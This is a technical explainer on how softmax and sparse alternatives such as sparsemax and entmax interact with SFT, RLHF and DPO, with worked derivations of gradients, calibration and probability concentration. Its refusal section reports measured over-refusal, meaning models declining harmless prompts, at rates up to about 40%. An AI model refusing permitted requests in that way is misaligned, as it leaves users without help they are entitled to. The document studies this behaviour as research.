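# Does the choice of output normalization shape the side effects of alignment fine-tuning?

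## What does the output layer do, and what does alignment fine-tuning change?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A final function, which is the softmax in almost every current model, then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, which they call pretraining. They then train it on example responses and human judgments so that it answers helpfully and declines dangerous requests. This second stage, alignment fine-tuning, often has side effects. The model concentrates probability on a few outputs, its probabilities stop matching how often it is right, and it refuses too often or too rarely.

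The softmax may contribute to the side effects of alignment fine-tuning. Other functions can also turn scores into probabilities, and some of them give poor candidates a probability of exactly zero. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a loss that depends on the probabilities, so every correction passes through the softmax on its way back into the network, and a different function would pass back different corrections.

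Pretrained models use the same softmax as aligned models but show the side effects far less, so the softmax can't be the whole cause. At most, it shapes what alignment training does. The direct test would be to run the same alignment training with two different output functions and compare the results. Few such experiments exist, so much of the argument has to rest on derivations and related evidence.

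### From hidden state to token

The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. Its last linear layer, the unembedding matrix *W*, has one row per vocabulary token, and multiplying it by *h* gives the logits *z*. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, their exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 13.89. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.532, 0.323, 0.119 and 0.026. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four would not change them. A token whose logit is 0.5 higher than another's is always about 1.65 times as likely. Every token has a probability above zero, however low its logit.

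The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) write a language model in this form in *Unintentional Unalignment*, using a softmax over *Wh* to compute each token's probability.

Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. For the four tokens above it does the following:

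| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.323 | 0.119 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.404 | 0.315 | 0.191 | 0.090 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same throughout. The last step is to pick a token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

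### How fine-tuning moves the logits

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example responses and raises their probability. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the sum of −log *p* over the example's tokens. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits as the predicted probabilities minus the target. If the example contains token 3, the gradient in the four-token case is (0.532, 0.323, −0.881, 0.026). A training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the third logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability.

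Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons instead. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score responses in line with their choices. The language model then trains for a high score, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the result of SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximize as

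$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* a response, *r* the reward, π_θ the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of departure. Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping responses diverse and with preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

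Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the reward model. It trains on triples of a prompt, a preferred response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

𝔼 is the average over the dataset, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction is a response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. If training starts from the reference model, both fractions initially equal 1, so the difference inside σ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

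The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of its earlier value. With β at 0.1, the difference inside σ is 0.161 and the loss falls to 0.616. Razin and colleagues call the drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland attribute part of where the lost probability goes to the softmax itself. When training pushes down an unlikely token, probability moves mostly to the token that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

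### Measuring the side effects

**Mass concentration** is the movement of probability onto fewer tokens or responses. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which for the four tokens above is 2.9 at temperature 1 and 2.1 at temperature 0.5. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average the entropy over the length of a response before exponentiating, and call the result the branching factor. They compared base and aligned models, mainly from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, and found that alignment divided the branching factor by two to five overall. At the first positions it fell by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Their aligned models had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so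 the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the narrowing. They also computed entropy after discarding the least likely tokens, so the absolute values depend partly on how they sampled.

Other studies look at a single position. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals, averages the entropy of the first generated token over 250 prompts per dataset. But low entropy at individual tokens does not guarantee that whole responses will be similar. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single next-token distribution, but give a toy model in which this fails for a sequence of two tokens. In that model, the slightly likelier first token (probability 0.51) is followed by a nearly even choice between two tokens, while the other is followed by a nearly certain one. Lowering the temperature makes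 the likelier first token more frequent, so over part of the temperature range the entropy of the two-token sequence rises even as each next-token distribution gets sharper. It therefore helps to compare whole sampled responses as well, for example by counting distinct word sequences, although Yang and colleagues warn that vocabulary size and response length distort such counts.

**Calibration** is agreement between the probability a model gives to its answers and how often those answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Their main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

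$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, which fall into two confidence bins. In the first bin, it answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. In the second, it answers 40 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.70. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The gap between overall confidence (0.83) and overall accuracy (0.76) is only 0.07, because overconfidence in the first bin and underconfidence in the second partly cancel. The ECE prevents this by taking the absolute value of each bin's gap before averaging.

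For language models, Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns the literal next token, from semantic calibration, which concerns the answer to a question regardless of wording. Drawing on earlier work, they describe both as fairly good after pretraining and worse after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

Measuring refusal requires at least two rates. The refusal rate on harmful prompts should be high, and the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model declines, should be low. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) pairs over-refusal with the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw unsafe content. Across 21 open-weight models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.032). Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and produced unsafe content on 0.30% of harmful ones, whereas a 7-billion-parameter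 DeepSeek-R1 model refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and produced unsafe content on 29.71% of harmful ones. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% even though all the models use the standard softmax, so the normalization alone doesn't set the rate.

An older result seems to contradict the 2026 audit. In *OR-Bench*, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. But they measured safety as the rejection of toxic prompts, so refusals raise both scores. The 2026 audit also counts a model as safe if it engages with a toxic prompt and gives a harmless answer. The two studies also used different models and prompts, and both results are probably correct for what each study measured.

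Measured refusal rates also depend on whether partial refusals count. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which proposes a method for adjustable safety, separates full from partial refusals on the hard subset of OR-Bench. Full refusals rose from 26.23% in the original model to 39.88% after SFT, but only to 30.11% with the new method. When partial refusals are included, the advantage nearly disappears, with 40.86% for SFT and 39.81% for the new method. Developers tend to report over-refusal of benign requests separately from failures on harmful ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model rarely over-refused benign requests but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

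### What the normalization is not

Output normalization is the function that converts logits to next-token probabilities. Four other parts of the system are closely related to it, and evidence about one of them is easily mistaken for evidence about the normalization.

Attention layers also use a softmax, which sets how much each earlier position in the text contributes to the current one. Researchers have tried sparse replacements for this softmax, but those change how the network builds its hidden state, so results about them don't carry over to the output layer.

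The training loss is harder to separate from the normalization. Cross-entropy and DPO both take the logarithm of a softmax probability, and the simple gradient of prediction minus target comes from combining the logarithm with the softmax. A normalization that gives exact zeros can't be used in either loss without modification, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An experiment that changes the normalization therefore usually changes the loss as well, and either change could cause any difference it finds.

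The penalty toward the reference model can concentrate probability without any contribution from the output layer. Rafailov and colleagues give the distribution that maximizes the RLHF objective, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here *r* is the response's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The exponential comes from that penalty and would appear under any output function that can represent the result. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. DPO has no separate penalty term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. A model that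 has collapsed onto one answer may therefore be close to the optimum of an objective with a weak penalty.

The decoding rule is the last step, and it picks a token using the probabilities. Besides greedy decoding, common rules are top-k, which samples among the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p, which samples from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to *p*. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives these rules and the softmax from one template, which maximizes the expected logit minus a regularization term, within any limits on the allowed tokens. An entropy term gives the softmax, and other terms give sparse distributions. Top-k therefore looks much like a sparse normalization mathematically, but truncation during generation leaves the weights as softmax training made them, whereas a normalization used in training changes the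 gradients. Decoding can still matter for the side effects. For example, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) addresses preserving refusals at high sampling temperatures, a problem that arises with the weights already fixed.

Cui et al. and Al Hasan and Biswas both ran their models at temperature zero (greedy decoding), where each token is the one with the largest logit. The ranking of the logits forms inside the network. In 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that "sorry" always ranked first by block 23 of 28. The softmax and its usual replacements keep the largest logit in first place, so swapping the function after training would not change the greedy responses or the refusal rates computed from them. If the softmax affects refusals measured in this way, it must do so through the gradients during training.

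## What can stand in place of the softmax?

Most of the known alternatives to the softmax are solutions of one optimization problem, the same template that Ji and colleagues apply to decoding rules. Given the logits *z*, choose the probability vector *p* that maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i z_i - \Omega(p)$$

The sum is the expected logit. Without a regularizer, the solution gives the top token all the probability, because that makes the sum largest. Ω is a regularizer, usually the negative of an entropy, and it penalizes concentration. When Ω is the negative of the Shannon entropy −Σ *p* log *p*, the solution is the softmax. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) develops the general theory.

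If Ω is half the squared length of *p*, the solution is sparsemax. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define it as a projection that returns the probability vector closest to *z* in Euclidean distance. The two definitions agree because ‖*p* − *z*‖² equals ‖*p*‖² − 2Σ*p_i z_i* + ‖*z*‖², and the last term doesn't depend on *p*.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, connect the softmax and sparsemax through the Tsallis entropies, a family with one parameter α:

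$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^{\alpha}\right)$$

As α approaches 1, H_α becomes Shannon's entropy. At α = 2 it is ½Σ*p*(1 − *p*), which differs from −½‖*p*‖² only by a constant. Using H_α in the optimization problem gives α-entmax, which is the softmax at α = 1, sparsemax at α = 2, and an intermediate mapping for values of α between 1 and 2. As α goes to infinity, the entropy vanishes and the top token gets all the probability.

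### Why some normalizations give exact zeros

Whether a token can have a probability of exactly zero depends on the slope of the entropy at zero. Moving a tiny amount of probability to a token that has none changes the expected logit by a finite amount per unit of probability. But the slope of Shannon's entropy term, −*p* log *p*, is −log *p* − 1, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. However low the token's logit is, the gain in entropy from a small enough move outweighs the loss in expected logit, so Shannon's entropy never allows a probability of zero.

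The Tsallis entropies with α above 1 have a finite slope at zero, 1/(α(α − 1)), which is 0.5 for sparsemax and about 1.33 for α = 1.5. A token with a low enough logit isn't worth including, and the best *p* leaves it out. For the tokens that remain, the gain from a little more probability must be the same everywhere, since otherwise a transfer between them would improve the total. Setting the gains equal and solving for *p* gives the entmax formula:

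$$p_i = \big[(\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The bracket with a plus sign replaces negative values with zero, and τ is the one threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The review *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) also traces sparsity to this cut-off. It writes the cut-off with a "*q*-exponential", whose index corresponds to 2 − α in the entmax formula, so an index taken from the physics literature may not equal α.

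### Computing the probabilities

At α = 2 the formula reduces to *p_i* = [*z_i* − τ]₊. Martins and Astudillo give a short algorithm for finding τ. It sorts the logits from largest to smallest, then finds the largest *k* for which 1 + *k* times the *k*-th logit exceeds the sum of the first *k* logits. The tokens with those *k* logits are the support, and τ is (the sum of those logits − 1) / *k*.

The four-token vocabulary from the previous section has logits 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The test passes for *k* = 1, because 3 > 2, and for *k* = 2, because 4 > 3.5, but fails for *k* = 3, because 2.5 < 4. The support is the first two tokens, τ is (3.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25, and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

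For α = 1.5 the formula is *p_i* = [*z_i*/2 − τ]₊², and finding τ means solving a quadratic equation. Peters and colleagues try each support size in turn. For the top ρ halved logits, with mean *M* and sum of squared deviations *S*, the candidate threshold is

$$\tau = M - \sqrt{\frac{1-S}{\rho}}$$

The right ρ puts the threshold τ between the smallest halved logit inside the support and the largest one outside it. Here the halved logits are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.5. With ρ = 2, τ would be 0.179, which is below 0.25, so the third token also belongs in the support. With ρ = 3, the mean is 0.667, *S* is 0.292 and τ is 0.181, which lies between −0.5 and 0.25 as required.

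| Normalization | Token 1 (logit 2) | Token 2 (1.5) | Token 3 (0.5) | Token 4 (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.532 | 0.323 | 0.119 | 0.026 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.671 | 0.324 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

The table holds the logits fixed, which makes the sparse normalizations look more concentrated. A network trained with sparsemax would learn different logits, and their scale strongly affects the probabilities. Dividing the four logits by 4 gives sparsemax probabilities of 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0, while doubling the original logits puts all the probability on the first token. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output of any of the three functions, and none of them reverses the order of two tokens.

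However, sparse normalizations create ties. Tokens 3 and 4 both have probability zero under sparsemax, although their logits differ by 1.5. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, call this weak order preservation and describe it as a lossy compression of the scores. Taking logarithms of softmax probabilities recovers the logits up to a constant, but sparsemax discards how far below the threshold a token was.

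### Where the probability goes when one logit changes

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives ∂*p_i*/∂*z_j*, and it describes how a small change in one logit moves every probability. For the softmax, raising *z_j* by a small δ increases the sum in the denominator by the fraction *p_j*δ. Every other probability shrinks by that same fraction, so

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$$

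where δ_ij is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. Tokens gain or lose in proportion to the probability they already have.

Under sparsemax, changing one token's logit affects the other tokens through the threshold τ. If token *j* is one of the |*S*| tokens in the support, raising *z_j* by ε raises τ by ε/|*S*|, which lowers the probability of every other token in the support by that amount, however likely the token was. The derivative of *p_i* with respect to *z_j* is therefore δ_ij − 1/|*S*| when both tokens are in the support, and zero otherwise.

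Peters and colleagues derive one expression that covers the whole family. Let *s_i* be *p_i* to the power 2 − α inside the support and zero outside it. Then

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = s_i\delta_{ij} - \frac{s_i s_j}{\sum_k s_k}$$

The weights *s_i* equal the probabilities at α = 1 (softmax), their square roots at α = 1.5, and 1 at α = 2 (sparsemax). Entmax with α = 1.5 therefore spreads a change more evenly than the softmax but less evenly than sparsemax.

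For the four tokens, the table below gives the rate at which each probability changes as the second logit falls.

| Normalization | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | +0.172 | −0.219 | +0.038 | +0.009 |
| 1.5-entmax | +0.320 | −0.347 | +0.027 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | +0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsemax shares probability equally only among tokens in the support, so it doesn't always spread it widely. Here the support has only two tokens, so everything that token 2 loses goes to token 1, compared with 79% under the softmax. With a larger support, the comparison reverses. For the logits 1, 0.8, 0.5 and −1, sparsemax gives probabilities of 0.567, 0.367, 0.067 and 0. Lowering the second logit by 0.09 takes 0.06 from token 2 and adds 0.03 each to tokens 1 and 3, even though token 1 was more than eight times as likely as token 3. The softmax would have given most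 of what token 2 lost to token 1. Whether a sparse normalization pushes probability toward the most likely token therefore depends on how many tokens are in the support.

The functions also differ in how strongly their probabilities respond to changes in the logits once a model is confident. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the softmax probability of either one changes at a rate of 0.0099 as its logit changes, compared with 0.25 when the two are equal. For 1.5-entmax, the rates are 0.091 and 0.354. For sparsemax, the rate is 0.5 in both cases. Peters and colleagues point out that sparsemax's Jacobian depends only on which tokens have nonzero probability, and suggest that gradients from other values of α may be more informative for this reason.

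Sparsemax gives the top token all the probability once its logit leads the second by 1 or more, because the second token enters the support only if 1 + 2*z*₂ exceeds *z*₁ + *z*₂, which means that *z*₁ − *z*₂ is less than 1. When the lead exceeds 1, every derivative is zero. For α-entmax the required lead is 1/(α − 1), which is 2 at α = 1.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1. With only two tokens, the softmax gives the leader a probability of just 0.731 at a lead of 1 and 0.881 at a lead of 2.

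### Losses that still work when a probability is zero

Cross-entropy fails with exact zeros because the loss is infinite if even one token in a training example has zero probability. Martins and Astudillo consider adding a small constant ε to every sparsemax probability before taking the logarithm, but the resulting loss is not convex in the logits. Its gradient is also zero when the correct token is well outside the support, because small changes to the logits leave that token's probability at zero. The network would then get no correction for excluding that token. Cross-entropy with the softmax avoids this because the 1/*p* from the logarithm cancels the *p* in the Jacobian.

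Fenchel-Young losses solve both problems. They compare two values of the optimization problem that defines the normalization, namely the best value for the current logits and the value at the target. With *p* now standing for the solution and *y* for the target, the loss is

$$L_\Omega(z;y) = \Big[\sum_i p_i z_i - \Omega(p)\Big] - \Big[\sum_i y_i z_i - \Omega(y)\Big]$$

For a single correct token, *y* is the vector *e_y*, with a 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The loss can't be negative, since *p* is the best choice by definition. For the normalizations above, it is convex in the logits and is zero only when *p* equals *y*. For the softmax, it is ordinary cross-entropy.

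In the four-token example, suppose the correct token is token 3. The sparsemax solution has an expected logit of 1.875 and an entropy of 0.1875, for a total of 2.0625. Putting all the probability on token 3 gives a total of 0.5, its logit, because a certain prediction has no entropy. The sparsemax loss is the difference between these totals, 1.5625, which is finite even though sparsemax gives token 3 probability zero. The loss is 2.131 for the softmax and 1.685 for 1.5-entmax.

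All these losses keep the gradient that cross-entropy has with the softmax, *p* − *e_y*. It takes this form because *p* already maximizes the first bracket, so a small change in the logits affects the loss only directly and not through the resulting change in *p*. With token 3 correct, the gradients are:

| Normalization and matching loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
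| Softmax | 0.532 | 0.323 | −0.881 | 0.026 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.671 | 0.324 | −0.995 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.750 | 0.250 | −1 | 0 |

A training step raises the score of token 3 under every normalization, even when token 3 is outside the support. Under the sparse normalizations, it no longer lowers the score of token 4. Pu and colleagues regard this missing gradient as a weakness, because the loss gives no signal about many wrong classes and is flat in many directions. With *m* tokens in the support, the sparsemax Jacobian has rank at most *m* − 1, whereas the rank of the softmax Jacobian is one less than the vocabulary size. But a wrong token with zero probability can't become any less likely at that position, and the correct token always receives a correction. The flatness may still slow learning, though their experiments concern recommendation rather than text generation.

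The finite slope that allows exact zeros also allows the loss to reach zero. Blondel and colleagues call the lead at which this happens the separation margin. It is 1 for sparsemax and 1/(α − 1) for entmax, the same leads at which the output becomes one-hot. Cross-entropy has no margin, so a larger lead always lowers the loss, even on examples that the model already gets right. *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) finds that the convergence of gradient descent depends on whether the loss has this margin. Reaching zero loss at the margin limits how much the logits grow, but it doesn't prevent overconfidence, because the correct token already has probability 1 at that point.

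Fenchel-Young losses give the right probabilities in the ideal case. Blondel and colleagues show that the expected loss is lowest when *p* equals the true distribution of outcomes, for sparse normalizations as well as for the softmax. Pu and colleagues prove that sparsemax and entmax are "top-*k* calibrated", but this concerns how classes are ranked, not whether confidence matches accuracy. For normalizations other than the softmax, however, minimizing a Fenchel-Young loss is generally not the same as maximizing likelihood, and summing the losses over a text doesn't give its log-probability.

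Fenchel-Young losses can replace cross-entropy, so SFT can use a sparse output. But the DPO loss breaks down if either the current model or the reference model assigns zero probability to any token of a response. Responses sampled from the current model always have positive probability under that model, but DPO usually trains on a fixed set of responses, which may come from people or other models.

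The KL penalty in RLHF, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), becomes infinite if the current model gives any probability to a token that has zero probability under the reference model. The reverse case causes no such problem, because *p* log *p* goes to zero with *p*, so a token with zero probability under the current model adds nothing to the penalty. With a sparse reference model, the penalty would therefore forbid some departures from the reference rather than just discourage them.

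Reinforcement learning brings the Jacobian back into the gradient because there is no target vector to subtract. For a choice among single tokens with rewards *r*, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to *z_i* is *p_i*(*r_i* − *r̄*) under the softmax, where *r̄* is the probability-weighted average reward. Under sparsemax, it is *r_i* minus the unweighted average reward over the support for tokens in the support, and zero for the rest. If token 3 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the derivative for token 3 is 0.105 under the softmax and 0.066 under 1.5-entmax. Under sparsemax it is zero because token 3 is outside the support, and the model would never sample the token and receive the reward. Token 3 could return to the support only if training on other prompts changed the shared weights.

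### Dense alternatives

Other candidates keep the shape of the softmax and replace the exponential with a different function *g*:

$$p_i = \frac{g(z_i)}{\sum_j g(z_j)}$$

*Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2018) says that *g* should be non-negative and increasing, its logarithm should be nonlinear, and the gradient of the log-probability should be numerically stable. The nonlinearity is meant to remedy the softmax bottleneck. A rectifier, which sets negative logits to zero, does not meet the stability requirement, and the formula divides by zero if all the logits are negative.

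Their own choice, sigsoftmax, multiplies the exponential by the logistic function, so that *g*(*z*) = *e^z* σ(*z*). It gives the four tokens 0.576, 0.324, 0.091 and 0.009. The logistic factor is close to 1 for large logits and close to *e^z* for very negative ones, so sigsoftmax penalizes low scores more heavily than the softmax does. Adding a constant to all the logits changes its output, which approaches that of the ordinary softmax as the constant increases.

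The spherical softmax squares each logit, and its main flaw is that a negative logit can get a higher probability than a positive one. In the example, the squares are 4, 2.25, 0.25 and 1, so token 4 gets a probability of 0.133 and token 3 only 0.033, even though token 3 has the higher logit. The Taylor softmax replaces the exponential with the first terms of its Taylor series, for instance 1 + *z* + *z*²/2. This is always positive, and it gives the example probabilities of 0.465, 0.337, 0.151 and 0.047. But it rises again as *z* falls below −1, so a token with a logit of −4 would tie with one at 2. Citing earlier work, Kanai and colleagues report that neither function outperforms the softmax when there are many outputs.

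The escort transform generalizes the spherical version by raising the absolute value of each score to a chosen power *k*:

$$p_i = \frac{|z_i|^k}{\sum_j |z_j|^k}$$

The escort transform comes from reinforcement learning. According to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), its inventors wanted to remedy the slow convergence of softmax policies and their sensitivity to the starting point. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) describe the underlying problem as saturation, in which a policy that has concentrated on poor actions gets almost no gradient and needs a great many updates to recover. When an unlikely action's score changes, its probability *p* changes in proportion to *p* under the softmax, but in proportion to *p* to the power 1 − 1/*k* under the escort transform.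 With *k* = 2, an action with a probability of one in a million responds in proportion to one in a thousand. The drawback is that the transform uses the absolute value of each score, so scores of −3 and 3 get the same probability.

The escort transform is easy to confuse with the escort distribution of Tsallis statistics, which raises existing probabilities to a power and rescales them. Applied to the softmax, that operation only changes the temperature.

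For all functions of this form, changing one logit doesn't change the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities. Any probability that a token loses therefore goes to the others in proportion to their current probabilities, as under the softmax. A different *g* changes how much probability moves and the gradients of the training loss, but it can't produce the equal sharing of sparsemax.

Capping the logits is a smaller change. A smooth cap replaces each logit with *c* tanh(*z*/*c*), which keeps it between −*c* and *c*, and then applies the ordinary softmax. No token can then be more than *e*^(2*c*) times as likely as another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a cap of 5 would limit the top token to a probability of about 0.31, which is too low for tokens that should be nearly certain, such as a closing bracket. A cap of 10 raises the limit to about 0.9999. The cap also multiplies the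 gradient by 1 − tanh²(*z*/*c*), so training barely moves logits close to the limit in either direction, which makes extreme logits hard to correct under a tight cap.

### Computing cost

The softmax needs one pass over the vocabulary to add up the exponentials and another to divide by the sum. Pu and colleagues list sparsemax and entmax as slower by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, because of sorting. Sparsemax can avoid this factor, since Blondel and colleagues and Martins and Astudillo both cite linear-time algorithms for it. The backward pass can take less computation than with the softmax, because it involves only the tokens with nonzero probability.

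The exact method for entmax with α = 1.5 needs only the largest logits, so a partial sort is enough when the support is small. For other values of α, Peters and colleagues use bisection. They start with an interval that must contain τ and repeatedly halve it, keeping the lower half if the probabilities at the midpoint sum to less than one and the upper half otherwise. In the example, the interval starts at 0 to 0.5, and its midpoint of 0.25 gives a sum of 0.81. The next interval is therefore 0 to 0.25, which contains the correct value of 0.181. A final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to exactly one.

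Peters and colleagues measured the speed of a German-to-English translation model with a vocabulary of about 18,000 words on a single graphics card. It processed 14,500 words per second with the softmax, 13,000 with the exact 1.5-entmax algorithm and 10,500 with bisection, so the sparse versions were about 10% and 28% slower. Larger vocabularies and full sorting widen the gap. In *Speeding Up Entmax*, Tezekbayev, Nikoulina and colleagues (2021) found that the softmax was almost twice as fast as fully sorted 1.5-entmax when translating from English to Russian, with a subword vocabulary of about 60,000. Sorting only the top 100 logits made training faster, but still slower than with the substitute they proposed.

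α-ReLU replaces the softmax with the entmax formula but fixes the threshold τ, so it doesn't have to search for it. Tezekbayev and colleagues set τ by running one batch through the untrained network with entmax and averaging the thresholds. A modified loss keeps the gradient equal to output minus target, and the function runs as fast as the softmax. But its outputs don't have to sum to one. In two trained translation models, the sums clustered around 1.24 and 1.09, which Tezekbayev and colleagues argue is consistent enough for comparing candidate translations. α-ReLU is less suitable for measuring calibration, because that requires probabilities, and dividing the outputs by their sum would change the gradient.

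In current language models, the output function probably takes a smaller share of the total computing time than in these translation models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, computing the logits takes about 524 million multiplications per position, while sorting them takes roughly 2 million comparisons. Sorting runs less efficiently than matrix multiplication on graphics cards, so these counts understate its relative running time. An occasional fine-tuning experiment with entmax should still be feasible.

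## Why does preference optimization concentrate probability under the softmax?

DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, which SFT never does directly. When the rejected token is already unlikely, this causes the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derive for a simple classifier with a softmax output.

### What happens when training pushes one token down

A training step that lowers log *p_y* is an SFT step in reverse. With step size η, it changes the logits by

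$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability. In the four-token example, suppose token 4 is rejected and η is 1. Its logit falls by 0.974, while the other three rise by 0.532, 0.323 and 0.119. The table shows the resulting probabilities and what happens if the step penalizes token 1 instead.

| Penalized token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
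|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.532 | 0.323 | 0.119 | 0.026 |
| Token 4 | 0.606 | 0.298 | 0.089 | 0.007 |
| Token 1 | 0.355 | 0.474 | 0.142 | 0.029 |

When the step penalizes token 4, token 1's probability rises by 0.074. Token 4 started at only 0.026 and loses 0.020, so the other 0.054 comes from tokens 2 and 3, even though their logits rise. They lose probability because the sum of the exponentials grows by half, mainly because of token 1. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the logarithm of this growth factor, about 0.40, and only token 1's logit does. When the step penalizes token 1 instead, the sum shrinks, so all the other tokens gain probability.

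Ren and Sutherland prove two results for any starting distribution and any step size. The penalized token always loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They describe three further patterns as trends:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely tokens tend to lose.
- The effect is stronger when the starting distribution is more peaked.
- It is also stronger when the penalized token is less likely.

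For small steps, all three trends follow from one condition. A token other than *y* gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

In the example with token 4 penalized, the right-hand side is 0.376, and token 2 falls just short of it. A more peaked distribution raises this threshold because its sum of squares is larger, while a more likely penalized token lowers it. If all tokens start out equally likely, the right-hand side is zero and the other tokens share the lost probability equally.

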